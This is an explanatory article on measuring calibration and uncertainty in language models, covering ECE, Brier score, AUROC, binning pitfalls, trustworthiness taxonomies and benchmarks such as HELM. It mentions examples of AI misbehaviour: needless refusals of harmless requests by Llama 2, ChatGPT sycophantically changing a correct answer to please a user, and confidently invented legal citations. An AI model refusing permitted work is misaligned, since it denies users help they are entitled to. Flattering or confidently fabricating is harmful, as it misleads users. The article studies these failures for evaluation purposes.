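# Uncertainty and calibration in the evaluation of trustworthy language models

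## What calibration measures and why it bears on trust

A language model is a computer program that takes in text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. To write an answer, the program picks a token, adds it to the text, computes new probabilities and repeats until the answer ends. The probability of the whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If the program draws tokens at random, in proportion to their probabilities, the same question can get different answers on different runs. Different strings can also express the same answer, such as "10 cents" and "$0.10", an example from *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026).

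Developers first train the model on a very large body of text, from which it learns its probabilities. They then train it further, in a stage called post-training, to follow instructions and answer in ways people prefer. Chatbots and agents that carry out tasks in software on someone's behalf have gone through both stages.

Trustworthiness covers the qualities that would justify relying on a language model. Surveys and benchmarks divide it into dimensions such as truthfulness, safety, fairness and robustness, and judge a model on each. Alignment is narrower. In *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use the term for whether a model's behaviour follows human goals or preferences. An alignment claim is a statement, offered with evidence, that a model behaves as its developers or society intend.

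Calibration is the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right. If a weather forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain on a hundred days, it should rain on about seventy of them. A calibrated model still makes mistakes, but at the rate its confidence implies.

Hu and colleagues argue that neither alignment nor calibration guarantees the other. A medical chatbot could refuse dangerous requests, keep patients' details private and answer in the format its developer asked for, yet attach 95% confidence to diagnoses that turn out right 70% of the time. It may then satisfy every behavioural rule its developer wrote down while being badly calibrated. Conversely, a model could estimate very accurately how likely a fraudulent email is to fool its reader, and then write the email. If the developer intends the model to express honest confidence, miscalibration is also a failure of alignment.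 But an alignment claim based only on tests of refusals and politeness doesn't show whether the model's confidence is accurate.

Calibration matters in practice because users cannot tell from accuracy alone which answers to check. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) compares two models that are both right 90% of the time. If one model's confidence drops on the answers it gets wrong, users can see which answers to look up. If the other model's confidence is the same throughout, users cannot use it to pick out the wrong 10%. The difference matters even more when another program acts on the output directly, without a person reading it.

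### Confidence, uncertainty and the evaluator's own doubt

Confidence is an estimate of the probability that a particular answer is correct. Uncertainty is how widely a model spreads its probability over the possible answers to a question. Many papers use the two words interchangeably, although they refer to different quantities.

Suppose we ask two models for the year of some event. The first puts half its probability on 1848 and half on 1849. The second puts half on 1848 and divides the rest equally among fifty other years. If we read those probabilities as confidence, both models have confidence 0.5 in 1848, but the second is far more uncertain about the question. A common measure of the spread is entropy, H = −Σ p log₂ p, where the sum runs over the possible answers. The entropy is 1 bit for the first model and about 3.8 bits for the second.

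Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Uncertainty Quantification and Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* that a model can also have low uncertainty about a question but low confidence in the answer it gives. A model that puts 95% of its probability on one answer has low uncertainty about the question. If it samples its output from this distribution, though, it will occasionally produce one of the unlikely answers, and its confidence in that answer will be low. Confidence helps a user decide whether to accept a given answer, while uncertainty is more useful for deciding whether the model should answer at all or look something up first.

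Many researchers also split uncertainty into two parts. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from the question itself, for instance from ambiguous wording, and no amount of training removes it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from missing knowledge and shrinks with more data. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, dispute this split for language models because the published definitions contradict one another and because a chatbot can resolve supposedly irreducible ambiguity by asking the user what they meant.

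The model's uncertainty about its answers, discussed so far, is separate from the evaluator's uncertainty about the test result. If a model gets 70 of 100 questions right, and those questions are a random sample of the ones that matter, its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 61% to 79%. Adding questions narrows that range but doesn't make the model more certain of its answers. With only forty questions, the accuracy of even a very confident model is poorly known. Calibration scores are also subject to the evaluator's uncertainty, which is large for some of them.

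### The calibration condition and four scores

A model is perfectly calibrated when

Pr(correct | confidence = t) = t, for every t between 0 and 1.

A model is calibrated if, for every confidence level t, a fraction t of the answers it gives with that confidence is correct. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of 100 predictions at confidence 0.8, of which about 80 should be right. The condition applies to the whole population of questions, and no finite test can confirm it exactly, since few answers in a test may share exactly the same confidence. Evaluators therefore sort answers into bins of similar confidence, such as 0.6 to 0.7 and 0.7 to 0.8, and assess each bin as a whole.

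A reliability diagram plots the result, with average confidence on the horizontal axis and the share of correct answers on the vertical axis. Points on the diagonal indicate perfect calibration, points below it overconfidence, and points above it underconfidence. Guo and colleagues used these diagrams to compare an old five-layer image classifier with a newer 110-layer one. The newer network was more accurate, but its confidence was well above its accuracy, while the older network's points lay near the diagonal. They warn that the diagram does not show how many answers are in each bin, so a large gap may come from only a few answers.

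Expected calibration error (ECE) boils the diagram down to one number:

ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / N) × |accₘ − confₘ|

Here nₘ is the number of answers in bin m, N is the total, accₘ is the share of that bin's answers that are right, and confₘ is the bin's average confidence. An ECE of 0.05 means that confidence and accuracy differ by five percentage points on average.

The Brier score needs no bins. It is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome:

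Brier = (1/N) Σᵢ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

where pᵢ is the confidence in answer i, and yᵢ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower is better for both scores.

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures discrimination, meaning how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Pick one right answer and one wrong answer at random:

AUROC = Pr(the right answer has the higher confidence), with a tie counting as half.

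An AUROC of 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means none. AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences, so a model that added ten points to every confidence would keep the same AUROC, but its calibration could get much worse.

Selective accuracy is a model's accuracy on the questions it answers when it is allowed to abstain. At coverage c, the evaluator keeps the fraction c of answers with the highest confidence, treats the rest as abstentions, and reports the share of kept answers that are right. If more confident answers are more likely to be right, selective accuracy rises as coverage falls.

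### Two models, each right on 70 answers of 100

Two models each answer 100 questions and get 70 right. Model A gives 90% confidence to 50 of its answers, of which 40 are right, and 60% confidence to the other 50, of which 30 are right. Model B gives 70% confidence to every answer.

Model A is ten points overconfident on half its answers and perfectly calibrated on the other half, so its ECE is 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.05. Its squared errors add up to 8.5 in the first group (40 × 0.01 + 10 × 0.81) and 12 in the second (30 × 0.16 + 20 × 0.36), for a Brier score of 20.5 / 100 = 0.205. For AUROC, there are 70 × 30 = 2,100 ways to pair a right answer with a wrong one. The right answer has the higher confidence in 800 pairs and ties in 1,000. Counting each tie as half gives (800 + 500) / 2,100, or about 0.62. Model B has an ECE of zero, a Brier score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21, and an AUROC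 of 0.5, because every pair is a tie.

| Score | Model A | Model B | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0.05 | 0 | B |
| Brier score | 0.205 | 0.210 | A |
| AUROC | 0.62 | 0.50 | A |
| Selective accuracy at 50% coverage | 80% | 70% | A |

Model B is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is useless for telling which answers are more likely to be right. Suppose a firm accepts answers above some confidence threshold and sends the rest to a human reviewer. With Model B, it must either review every answer or review none and let all 30 mistakes through. With Model A, it can set the threshold at 75%, review half the answers and let 10 mistakes through.

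Calibration still matters. A firm that trusted Model A's stated 90% confidence would expect 5 mistakes among the 50 answers it accepted, but would get 10. The firm can use discrimination to decide which answers to review first, but it needs calibration to estimate how much risk remains in the ones it doesn't review. A model can have either without the other, and you usually can't tell from a single score in a results table which one is missing.

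### What makes a scoring rule proper

The ranking by ECE looks perverse because of a general weakness in the metric. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note that anyone can push ECE towards zero by giving every answer a confidence equal to the model's overall accuracy, as Model B does. A proper scoring rule addresses this by ensuring that no other report has a better expected score than the true probability. It is strictly proper if every other report has a worse expected score.

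The Brier score passes this test, and the proof is short. Suppose an answer has a true probability p of being right and the model reports q. The expected score is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

The second term does not depend on the report. The first is zero when q = p and positive otherwise, so honest reporting is the only best strategy. Log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to what happened, is also strictly proper.

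Many reasonable-looking scoring rules fail to reward honest confidence reports. One such rule penalizes the distance between confidence and outcome instead of its square. If the true probability is 0.7, an honest report of 0.7 has an expected penalty of 0.42, while a report of 1.0 has an expected penalty of only 0.30. A developer who trained or selected models by that rule would reward exaggeration.

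A proper score is somewhat hard to interpret because it mixes calibration with discrimination. Berta, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *V-ECE*, set out the standard decomposition, in which the expected value of any proper score is a calibration error plus a remainder that no relabelling of the model's confidences can remove. Model A's Brier score of 0.205 splits into a calibration error of 0.005 and a remainder of 0.200. The 0.005 comes from squaring the ten-point gap on half the answers, and it would vanish if the model reported 80% instead of 90%. Model B's 0.210 is all remainder. Forecasters often split the remainder again, into the variance that comes from overall accuracy (0.210 for both models) minus resolution, which is larger when accuracy at each confidence level differs more from the average. Model A's resolution is 0.010 and Model B's is zero.

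Neither a good nor a poor Brier score proves whether a model is calibrated. *Evaluating model calibration in classification* (2019) makes the same point about expected scores in general, noting that a calibrated classifier can still score far from the ideal one.

Confidence signals from real models can also have similar calibration but different resolution. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) compared a model's verbal confidence, the consensus in its behaviour, and its internal states. Their ECEs were 0.036, 0.043 and 0.037 respectively. The 95% interval for the difference between best and worst ran from −0.016 to 0.027, which did not support the study's pre-registered hypothesis that the ECEs would differ. Yet behavioural consensus had more than double the resolution of verbal confidence. Each signal's pooled ECE was calculated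 on a different set of questions, which may account for part of the contrast. Still, a comparison of ECE alone would have made the three signals look interchangeable.

### How bins distort ECE

The choice of bins can hide miscalibration. If 35 of Model A's 60% answers in the worked example were right instead of 30, the model would be ten points underconfident on that half of its answers and ten points overconfident on the other half. Ten equal bins would keep the two groups separate and give an ECE of 0.10. Two equal bins would put both groups in the upper bin, where average confidence and accuracy are both 75%, and give the same model an ECE of zero.

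Wide bins, then, can hide errors by letting them cancel. Narrow bins can show errors that don't exist, because they hold few answers and chance alone can produce a gap between confidence and accuracy. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model gives ten answers at 70% confidence in one bin. Exactly seven will be correct only about 27% of the time. In every other case, the bin shows a gap of at least ten percentage points. ECE counts the size of each gap and ignores its direction, so these chance gaps don't cancel across bins.

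In *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020) simulated an image classifier that was perfectly calibrated by construction, drew test sets of 200 answers, and computed ECE with 15 bins of equal width. Over a million repetitions, the measured error was systematically well above the true error of zero. Bins that each hold the same number of answers did better than bins of equal width, as did a method that keeps adding bins as long as accuracy still rises from each bin to the next. When they used each measure to pick the best way of correcting the confidences of ten real image classifiers, standard ECE agreed with their most careful estimate of the truth in three cases, and the method that adds bins agreed in seven.

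*Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error* (2024) shows that the number of bins that best balances wide against narrow bins grows with the cube root of the number of test questions. The bound on the estimation error shrinks at the same rate, so halving it takes eight times as many questions.

Some of ECE's problems come from its definition, so no choice of bins can fix them. *How Flawed Is ECE?* (Chidambaram, McSwiggen and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with two equally common inputs, where the correct label is always 0 for the first and always 1 for the second. A model that predicts 0.5 for both has an ECE of zero. If its predictions change to 0.499 for the first and 0.501 for the second, the model separates the two inputs perfectly, but its ECE rises to 0.499.

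Chidambaram and colleagues tested whether these jumps matter in practice by adding a little random noise to the models' outputs, which smooths the jumps away, and comparing the smoothed error with ordinary binned ECE. The two were nearly identical on three standard image benchmarks, which suggests that the problem is rare among image classifiers. It is less clear that this result carries over to language models. When the set of possible inputs is finite, the jumps can only happen where a model gives exactly the same confidence to different cases. A language model that writes its confidence as a percentage may well do that all the time, by repeating a few round numbers.

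One response is to use a steadier measure, the distance from calibration, which is the smallest average change to a model's confidences that would make it perfectly calibrated. In the two-input example it is at most 0.001, which matches the intuition that almost nothing changed. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024), a textbook, warns that binned ECE can be arbitrarily far from the unbinned version and offers the distance as an alternative. According to the textbook, a critical advantage of both the distance and binned ECE over unbinned ECE is that evaluators can put error bounds on them without assumptions about the data. *A Unifying Theory of Distance from Calibration* (2022) offers a fix for evaluators who prefer to keep their bins, which is to add the bin width to binned ECE. The sum is enough to certify that a model is close to calibrated.

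Other proposed measures do not use bins. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026), which deals with models that grade other models' answers, sorts the answers by confidence and keeps a running total of outcome minus confidence. The total falls steadily where the model is overconfident, and the score is the difference between the total's highest and lowest points. Berta and colleagues fit a correction to the model's confidences on one part of the test data and measure how much it improves a proper score on the rest. Any improvement must come from correcting miscalibration, so on average the estimate never exceeds the true error, whereas binned ECE tends to overestimate it. On test problems with known answers, their method was among the most accurate of 17 for two-way classification.

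None of these has displaced binned ECE, which is easy to compute and draw. Its continued use is tolerable as long as readers remember that ECE values from different binning schemes, or from tests of very different sizes, are not directly comparable. The evaluator's uncertainty also applies to ECE, and *A Confidence Interval for the ℓ2 Expected Calibration Error* (2024) derives a confidence interval for a squared version of the measure.

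### Comparing models of different accuracy

Models A and B had the same accuracy, which made the comparison clean. Real models seldom do. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Calibration Rankings Reverse*, show what goes wrong with a model that gives every answer the same confidence q. If its accuracy is a, and q is at least as high as a, then

ECE = q − a and Brier = q² + a(1 − 2q).

When q is above one half, both scores improve as accuracy rises. If two models give every answer 100% confidence, but one is right 90% of the time and the other 60%, their ECEs are 0.10 and 0.40, even though they express the same confidence. Across 40 comparisons between pairs of open-weight models, Yang and colleagues found a correlation of −0.67 between the difference in accuracy and the difference in ECE.

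Their main remedy is to compare two models only on the questions that both get right or both get wrong. These questions typically made up about 78% of a test. In this comparison, many apparent advantages shrank, and the model with the better raw score often came out worse.

The raw scores were not obviously mistaken, however. A user who believes a model's stated confidence of 100% is safer with the more accurate model. In the matched comparison, any confidence above zero counts as an error on questions that both models get wrong, so even a perfectly calibrated model would score badly on those questions. The matched scores are good evidence about which of two models is more prone to overconfidence on the same material. But to find out whether answers given with 70% confidence are right 70% of the time on the questions a user will actually ask, the evaluator still needs each model's full set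 of answers.

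## How literature surveys divide trustworthiness, and where they put calibration

Designers of trustworthiness benchmarks often start from a literature survey, which sorts published work on language models under headings. If the survey has no heading for calibration, the designers may not collect models' confidence in their answers, and evaluators then can't check it.

### Seven categories and 29 sub-categories

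Liu, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Trustworthy LLMs*, wanted to give developers a practical way to evaluate alignment, because they found no clear guidance on how to do it. Their taxonomy has seven categories and 29 sub-categories:

- Reliability: misinformation, hallucination, inconsistency, miscalibration and sycophancy.
- Safety: violence, unlawful conduct, harms to minors, adult content, mental health issues and privacy violations.
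- Fairness: injustice, stereotypes, preference bias (such as political leanings) and unequal performance for different users.
- Resistance to misuse: propaganda, cyberattacks, social engineering and leaks of copyrighted text.
- Explainability and reasoning: lack of interpretability, limited logical reasoning and limited causal reasoning.
- Social norms: toxicity, unawareness of emotions and cultural insensitivity.
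- Robustness: prompt attacks, shifts in the kind of input, interventional effects and poisoning attacks, in which someone plants harmful examples in the training data.

They chose these headings partly by estimating how many applications a failure would damage and how badly, and partly by drawing on research in fields as different as information security and moral philosophy. They call reliability foundational because unreliable answers hurt almost every use of a language model. They don't claim the list is complete.

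They also present the whole list as requirements for alignment. On this view, a badly calibrated model is less aligned, whereas Hu and colleagues treat alignment and calibration as separate properties.

Liu and colleagues define reliability as giving correct, truthful and consistent answers with proper confidence. Misinformation is an unintended false statement, often learned from the training data. Hallucination is made-up content that contradicts the user's source text or that no source can confirm. Inconsistency means giving different answers to the same question. For example, ChatGPT calculated 300 + 200 × 190 as 8,900, but got the correct 38,300 when prompted to show the steps. Sycophancy means agreeing with a user's mistaken belief. ChatGPT correctly calculated 10 × 10 + 5 as 105, then changed its answer to 150 because the user thought that was right.

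### Miscalibration as overconfidence

Liu and colleagues describe miscalibration mainly as overconfidence, which they trace partly to the polarised opinions in internet text. In their example from June 2023, ChatGPT answered that Argentina had won the football World Cup twice, and when the user asked whether it was sure, it replied that it was certain. The answer was out of date because Argentina had won a third title in December 2022.

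A single confident mistake doesn't show that a model is miscalibrated, though, since even a well-calibrated model makes some. Their discussion also leaves out underconfidence, as when a model hedges answers it nearly always gets right.

An evaluator can ask a model for its confidence or read the probabilities it gives to its tokens, and the two can disagree. Liu and colleagues asked text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model, which partner in a relationship people often see as more emotional, with the options "women", "men" and "refuse to answer". The model chose "women" and stated 80% confidence, but its token probability for that option was 0.99. They report that the two measures mostly match, but add that a match wouldn't prove calibration, since both could be wrong together. The question also has no agreed factual answer, so the example can expose a mismatch between the two measures but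 can't show which one is better calibrated.

Liu and colleagues then review several remedies for poor calibration. Developers can rescale a model's output probabilities or train it to express uncertainty in words. The training needs unusually detailed labels, such as a record that people prefer option A 80% of the time. Developers can also let the model abstain when its certainty is low, or use conformal prediction, which returns a set of answers that contains the right one at a chosen rate. Liu and colleagues cite a study in which calibration methods worsened performance on familiar kinds of data and brought only marginal gains on unfamiliar ones. They conclude that language models are generally poorly calibrated and that these methods partly fix the problem.

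### Reliability, truthfulness and honesty in other surveys

Zhuang, Chen and colleagues (2023) place calibration similarly in *Through the Lens of Core Competency*, but they start from the tasks that researchers use to test language models. They grouped more than 540 of these tasks by the ability each one tests, which gave them four competencies: knowledge, reasoning, reliability and safety. Under reliability they discuss hallucination and "uncertainty and calibration".

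They give calibration more weight than its place in the list suggests. They write that a trustworthy model must be able to state accurately how confident it is in its response. They also note that HELM, a benchmark from Stanford, includes calibration among its general metrics, and that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions until post-training made its calibration much worse.

But Zhuang and colleagues put some rather different measurements under the same heading. One uses SelfAware, a dataset that includes unanswerable questions, to score how accurately a model declines them. This tests abstention. A model could decline every unanswerable question and still be far too sure of its answers to the rest.

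Sun, Huang and colleagues reviewed 600 papers from the previous five years for *TrustLLM* (latest version March 2024). Two researchers screened the papers for relevance and soundness. The team then coded the themes it found and arrived at eight dimensions of trustworthiness: truthfulness, safety, fairness, robustness, privacy, machine ethics, transparency and accountability.

None of the eight has a heading for calibration. Truthfulness, the likeliest place for one, has four groups of tests:

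- Misinformation tests ask factual questions, or ask the model to check claims against evidence that the evaluators supply.
- Hallucination tests use multiple-choice questions and ask the model to spot made-up content in answers, dialogues and summaries.
- Sycophancy tests check whether the model's answers shift with the user's persona or stated preferences.
- Adversarial factuality tests put a false premise in the question, for instance that the Atlantic is the largest ocean, and check whether the model corrects it.

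These tests score correctness, similarity between texts, or how often an answer changes. In the multiple-choice hallucination test, Sun and colleagues describe the model's choice as the option with the highest log probability. The procedure therefore involves a confidence for every question, but the score depends only on whether the top option was correct.

Their scheme does include some self-knowledge, under machine ethics. They test "capability awareness" with 600 questions about tasks that a text model can't do by itself, such as checking a live stock price. One question is about the model's defensive driving skills, and the correct reply is that it can't drive. A model can pass such a test even if it can't identify which of its answers about history are likely to be wrong. No model can be too well calibrated in the statistical sense, but Sun and colleagues use the word differently when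 they warn that Llama 2, a family of models from Meta, may be "overly calibrated towards exhibiting trustworthiness", meaning that it refuses harmless requests.

A year later, many of the same researchers published *On the Trustworthiness of Generative Foundation Models* (Huang, Gao and colleagues, 2025), which introduced TrustGen, a benchmark that generates fresh test cases instead of reusing a fixed set. For language models, truthfulness now covers hallucination, sycophancy and honesty. The paper defines honesty as the capacity of models to state "what they believe and what is factually accurate", and calls calibration a core component of it.

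But their honesty test doesn't measure it. The test covers six kinds of situation in which a model should admit a limit or correct the user. For example, a user might ask a model without web access for the current most-watched films on Netflix, or ask a text-only model to describe the mood of the people in a photo. Another language model judges the responses. The "honest rate" is the share it rates as honest, and the "combined honest rate" is the share it rates as both honest and helpful. Neither rate uses the model's confidence in its answers, so a chatbot could score perfectly by admitting that it can't browse the web or see pictures, and still be very overconfident about medieval history.

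Huang and colleagues come closer to testing confidence in one of their sycophancy tests. The user asks a factual question, then casts doubt on the answer by asking, for example, "Are you sure?", and the evaluators measure how often the model changes its answer. Switching is a behavioural sign of low confidence. But the rate doesn't show whether the model switches more often when its first answer was wrong, so it can't show how well switching distinguishes wrong answers from right ones.

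### What overlapping headings do to a score

Sun and colleagues complain that some earlier taxonomies draw such fine distinctions that their sub-categories overlap, which makes it hard to build clear benchmarks. They apparently mean DecodingTrust, a test battery for GPT models, and the taxonomy of Liu and colleagues.

The complaint is fair, since Liu and colleagues themselves say that hallucination can count as a form of misinformation, that miscalibrated confidence can lead to hallucination, and that sycophancy is partly related to inconsistency. They also concede that legal requirements already cover harms to minors, which they list separately because the issue is morally important.

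Headings can overlap even when a survey uses few of them. Sun and colleagues test factual question answering under both misinformation and hallucination. Zhuang and colleagues use only four competencies, but they list the TruthfulQA dataset among the tests of world knowledge and then describe it as the most popular measure of hallucination, which belongs to reliability. The same wrong answer would therefore lower a model's score for two competencies. Averaging scores across such headings gives extra weight to whatever they share.

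A taxonomy is good evidence of which problems researchers have worked on, but it can miss relevant papers. Sun and colleagues searched for keywords such as "trustworthy" and "trustworthiness", so they may have missed calibration papers that use the term "uncertainty quantification" instead. A taxonomy can also give researchers a common vocabulary, but surveys still use some terms differently. Liu and colleagues put prompt attacks under robustness. Sun and colleagues put jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safety training, under safety, and use robustness for ordinary difficulties such as typing errors and unfamiliar inputs. A model that handles typing errors well but is vulnerable to jailbreaks would therefore count as robust in Sun and colleagues' scheme but not in Liu and colleagues'.

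Qualities listed under separate headings may still depend on one another. To find out, researchers would have to score many models and check which scores rise and fall together, or change one quality through training and measure the effect on the others. The available results suggest a good deal of dependence. Sun and colleagues found that models less prone to sycophancy were also better at correcting false premises, and Huang and colleagues conclude that improvements in one dimension often influence others.

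A survey may also list dimensions that are hard to measure. Sun and colleagues listed eight dimensions but built tests for only six, because they found transparency and accountability too difficult to benchmark.

### Four facets of miscalibration

Hu and colleagues respond to the overlaps in the opposite way. Instead of looking for cleaner divisions, they propose that failures as different as hallucination, repetitive writing and needless refusals are all forms of miscalibration. In each case the evaluator compares some signal from the model with the target it ought to match. They distinguish four facets:

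- Probabilistic miscalibration compares the outcomes that a model samples with a distribution that the prompt specifies. If a user asks OpenAI's GPT-4o for a random number between 1 and 10, it may answer 7 more than 60% of the time, when the target is 10%.
- Semantic miscalibration compares the model's confidence in a claim with how often such claims are correct. This is the ordinary meaning of the word, and confident hallucination belongs here.
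- Distributional miscalibration compares the spread of a model's answers, where many answers would be valid, with a reference distribution such as the variety in human writing. Clichéd stories and stereotyped characters are examples.
- Metacognitive miscalibration compares the model's estimate of its own competence, or of the value of an action, with the success or benefit that follows. A model with this fault might search the web for facts it already knows, or spend nearly a thousand tokens on 2 + 3.

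The facets can overlap, and Hu and colleagues call the distinctions between them "functional rather than ontological". The distinctions are meant to suggest what to measure. For example, a medical model that settles on a diagnosis with too little evidence may be too confident in the diagnosis (semantic), fail to recognise that it should ask another question (metacognitive), or favour common diseases over plausible rarer ones (distributional). An accuracy score alone would not separate these faults. Hu and colleagues suggest giving the model pairs of cases, one with enough information and one without, and recording both its confidence and whether it answers, asks or abstains.

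The scheme works less well when the evaluator has to choose the target. A factual claim is either right or wrong, so its target is fixed. For a story or a book recommendation, the reference distribution could be what published authors write, what readers enjoy, or what a particular community would say about itself. The same model could look well calibrated against one reference and badly calibrated against another.

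Hu and colleagues explain needless refusals as an inflated estimate of the probability that a request is harmful, but the decision to refuse also depends on a threshold. Suppose each of 100 requests has a 2% chance of being harmful, and a model estimates this chance correctly. If its developer has told it to refuse anything above 1%, it will refuse all 100, of which about 98 are harmless. The model's estimate is perfectly calibrated, and the fault, if it is one, lies in the threshold. Hu and colleagues recognise this gap between estimate and decision in their medical example, where a model may express low confidence and answer anyway because its policy favours responding.

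### Are they really one problem?

Hu and colleagues consider the objection that the four facets have separate causes. Models may pick up human habits about random numbers from their training data, state falsehoods because they lack knowledge, repeat clichés because post-training rewards a single best response, and misjudge their abilities because nobody trained them to monitor themselves. Each cause would then have its own remedy, such as a database of facts, more randomness in sampling or a better safety filter. Developers could also train a specialist model for each kind of job and use a router to send each request to the right one.

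They reply that such remedies are patches. A database supplies facts but doesn't change the model's confidence. More randomness makes every answer more varied, even when a question has only one correct answer. Routing requires an estimate of which specialist can handle a request, which is itself a metacognitive estimate, and a request for a creative but factually accurate story about Marie Curie doesn't belong to any one specialist.

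The point about the router is good, because any system that chooses between components needs sound estimates of what each can do, but it doesn't establish a common cause. Hu and colleagues first call their framework "diagnostic rather than causal", but they end this reply by saying that all four facets share an inability to represent uncertainty accurately, and that lasting progress requires "targeting this root". Some of their own evidence counts against this, because it shows models failing to act on a probability they can state correctly. When a prompt specifies that a coin lands heads 70% of the time, models can report that figure, but the probabilities they sample from don't match it.

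Hu and colleagues have some evidence of a shared influence, since post-training seems to reduce both the diversity of a model's output and its calibration. But one training process can cause two different faults. A stronger case would need an experiment in which improving one facet also improved the others. They argue for a research programme and don't report such an experiment.

Calibration may not improve by itself as models become more capable. Hu and colleagues cite a study by Cao, Valiant and Liang of models with 0.5 billion to 70 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. The larger models accumulated errors during generation at essentially the same rate as the smaller ones. Hu and colleagues add that larger models can produce less varied output.

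This shows that larger models aren't necessarily better calibrated in every sense. It is weaker evidence about semantic calibration, because Cao, Valiant and Liang studied the entropy of generated text, not whether confidence in an answer matches accuracy. Huang and colleagues mention research in which calibration often improved with scale and, for confidence stated in words, with post-training. Optimists about scale may be wrong about diversity but right about factual confidence, which is another reason to measure the facets separately.

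The remaining objection is that perfect calibration may be undesirable, because users often want the single best answer and can find hedging evasive. Hu and colleagues answer that a system can have a confidence estimate without displaying it. It can give the user a plain answer and use the estimate to decide when to look something up or call in a human reviewer.

This reply succeeds for semantic and metacognitive miscalibration, since a hidden estimate does the user no harm and the developer can ignore it. It is less convincing for distributional miscalibration, where there may be no hidden number to withhold because the variety is in the answers themselves. Someone who asks for one book to read on holiday may be better off with the model's best guess than with a random pick from the full range of human taste. Hu and colleagues allow for such cases when they say that perfect calibration may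 not be achievable, or even desirable, in every use.

### Where an invented citation ends up

The table sets the schemes side by side.

| Scheme | Dimensions | Place of calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Reliability, safety, fairness, resistance to misuse, explainability and reasoning, social norms, robustness | Sub-heading of reliability |
| Zhuang and colleagues | Knowledge, reasoning, reliability, safety | Sub-heading of reliability, with uncertainty |
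| Huang and colleagues | Truthfulness, safety, fairness, robustness, privacy, machine ethics, advanced AI risk | Part of honesty in the text, absent from the honesty score |
| HELM | Seven general metrics | Separate metric |
| Sun and colleagues | Truthfulness, safety, fairness, robustness, privacy, machine ethics, transparency, accountability | Absent as a heading |
| Hu and colleagues | Probabilistic, semantic, distributional and metacognitive facets | Common root |

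Suppose a lawyer asks a chatbot for a precedent. It replies with the name, court and year of a case that doesn't exist, and says it is certain.

Liu and colleagues would class the made-up case as a hallucination and the false certainty as miscalibration, so the reply fails under two sub-headings of reliability. Zhuang and colleagues would divide it the same way. A sub-heading for calibration reminds evaluators to look at confidence, but it also ties calibration to factual questions. An evaluator who followed either scheme literally would have no prompt to check whether a safety filter's estimates of harm are calibrated, or whether a model is more overconfident with some groups of users than with others.

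A separate metric avoids that restriction because evaluators can apply it to any task that yields a confidence and a correct answer. On a set of legal questions, the invented case would count once as an error in the accuracy score, and the model's certainty about it would add to the calibration error.

Sun and colleagues would call the reply a hallucination, and they give imaginary references in an academic paper as an example. Their scheme has no place for the model's certainty, so it treats "I am certain" and "please check this, I may be misremembering" alike, although the second might save the lawyer from citing the case in court. Their hallucination tests might also miss the fault, because the model has to pick correct options or judge existing text, and never has to supply a citation of its own. The scheme of Huang and colleagues also classes the invented case as a hallucination, and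 could count the failure to admit ignorance as dishonesty.

Hu and colleagues use almost exactly this example, a hallucinated legal citation, and place it under two facets. The semantic fault is that the model's confidence in the case was far higher than the chance that it existed. The metacognitive fault is that the model answered from memory when it should have searched a legal database or declined. A model could correct the first fault but keep the second if it internally assigned the case a 20% chance of being real and cited it anyway. Better confidence estimates would then not help the lawyer unless the developer also changed the rule for when the model should answer.

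## What test batteries found across the dimensions

A test battery is a set of tests that researchers run on many models under the same conditions, usually with at least one test for each dimension of trustworthiness. The best-known batteries date from 2022 to 2025. Most of the models they ranked are now obsolete, but researchers still reuse the batteries' datasets and scoring rules. The batteries also raised the question of whether models become more trustworthy as they become more capable, or as developers train them to follow human preferences, and researchers are still trying to answer it.

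### From a dimension to a number

*DecodingTrust* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) measures stereotyping with statements that link 24 demographic groups to 16 stereotype topics, such as greed or leadership skills. Each pairing is worded in three ways, which gives 1,152 statements. The model receives one statement per prompt and has to say whether it agrees. A grader sorts the replies into yes, no and neutral, and the metric is the share of statements the model agrees with. Aggregation then combines this share with other results into a score for the whole dimension.

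Several batteries measure toxicity, meaning abusive or offensive text, with Perspective API, a commercial classifier that scores a text from 0 to 1. Evaluators often use another language model to grade open-ended answers. Mistakes by either grader affect the tested model's score.

The prompt can matter as much as the model. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (Liang, Bommasani et al., 2022), which introduced HELM, tried different ways of asking multiple-choice questions. One shows the model all the options at once. Another presents each option separately and picks the one to which the model assigns the highest probability. On HellaSwag, where the model has to choose the most plausible continuation of a short text, Meta's OPT scored 30.2% when shown all the options at once and 79.1% when shown them separately.

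The format can also change which model looks better. On OpenBookQA, a set of common-sense questions, OPT and a model from Anthropic scored almost the same with separate options, at 44.6% and 44.4%. With the exam format, OPT fell to 30.9% and Anthropic's model rose to 69.6%. A battery that gives every model the same format may therefore still favour some models.

### Calibration in HELM

HELM's main advance was coverage. Before it, published results for the average model covered only 17.9% of HELM's 16 core tasks. Liang and colleagues ran 30 models on nearly all of these tasks and, where possible, measured each model's accuracy, calibration, robustness, fairness, bias, toxicity and efficiency on each task.

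Holistic Evaluation of Language Models measured calibration on every core task except the two that involve summarising news articles. A model's confidence was the probability it assigned to its own answer. The paper sorted answers by confidence into ten bins of equal size to compute expected calibration error (ECE). It also reported selective accuracy for the most confident tenth of answers and as an average over all levels of coverage.

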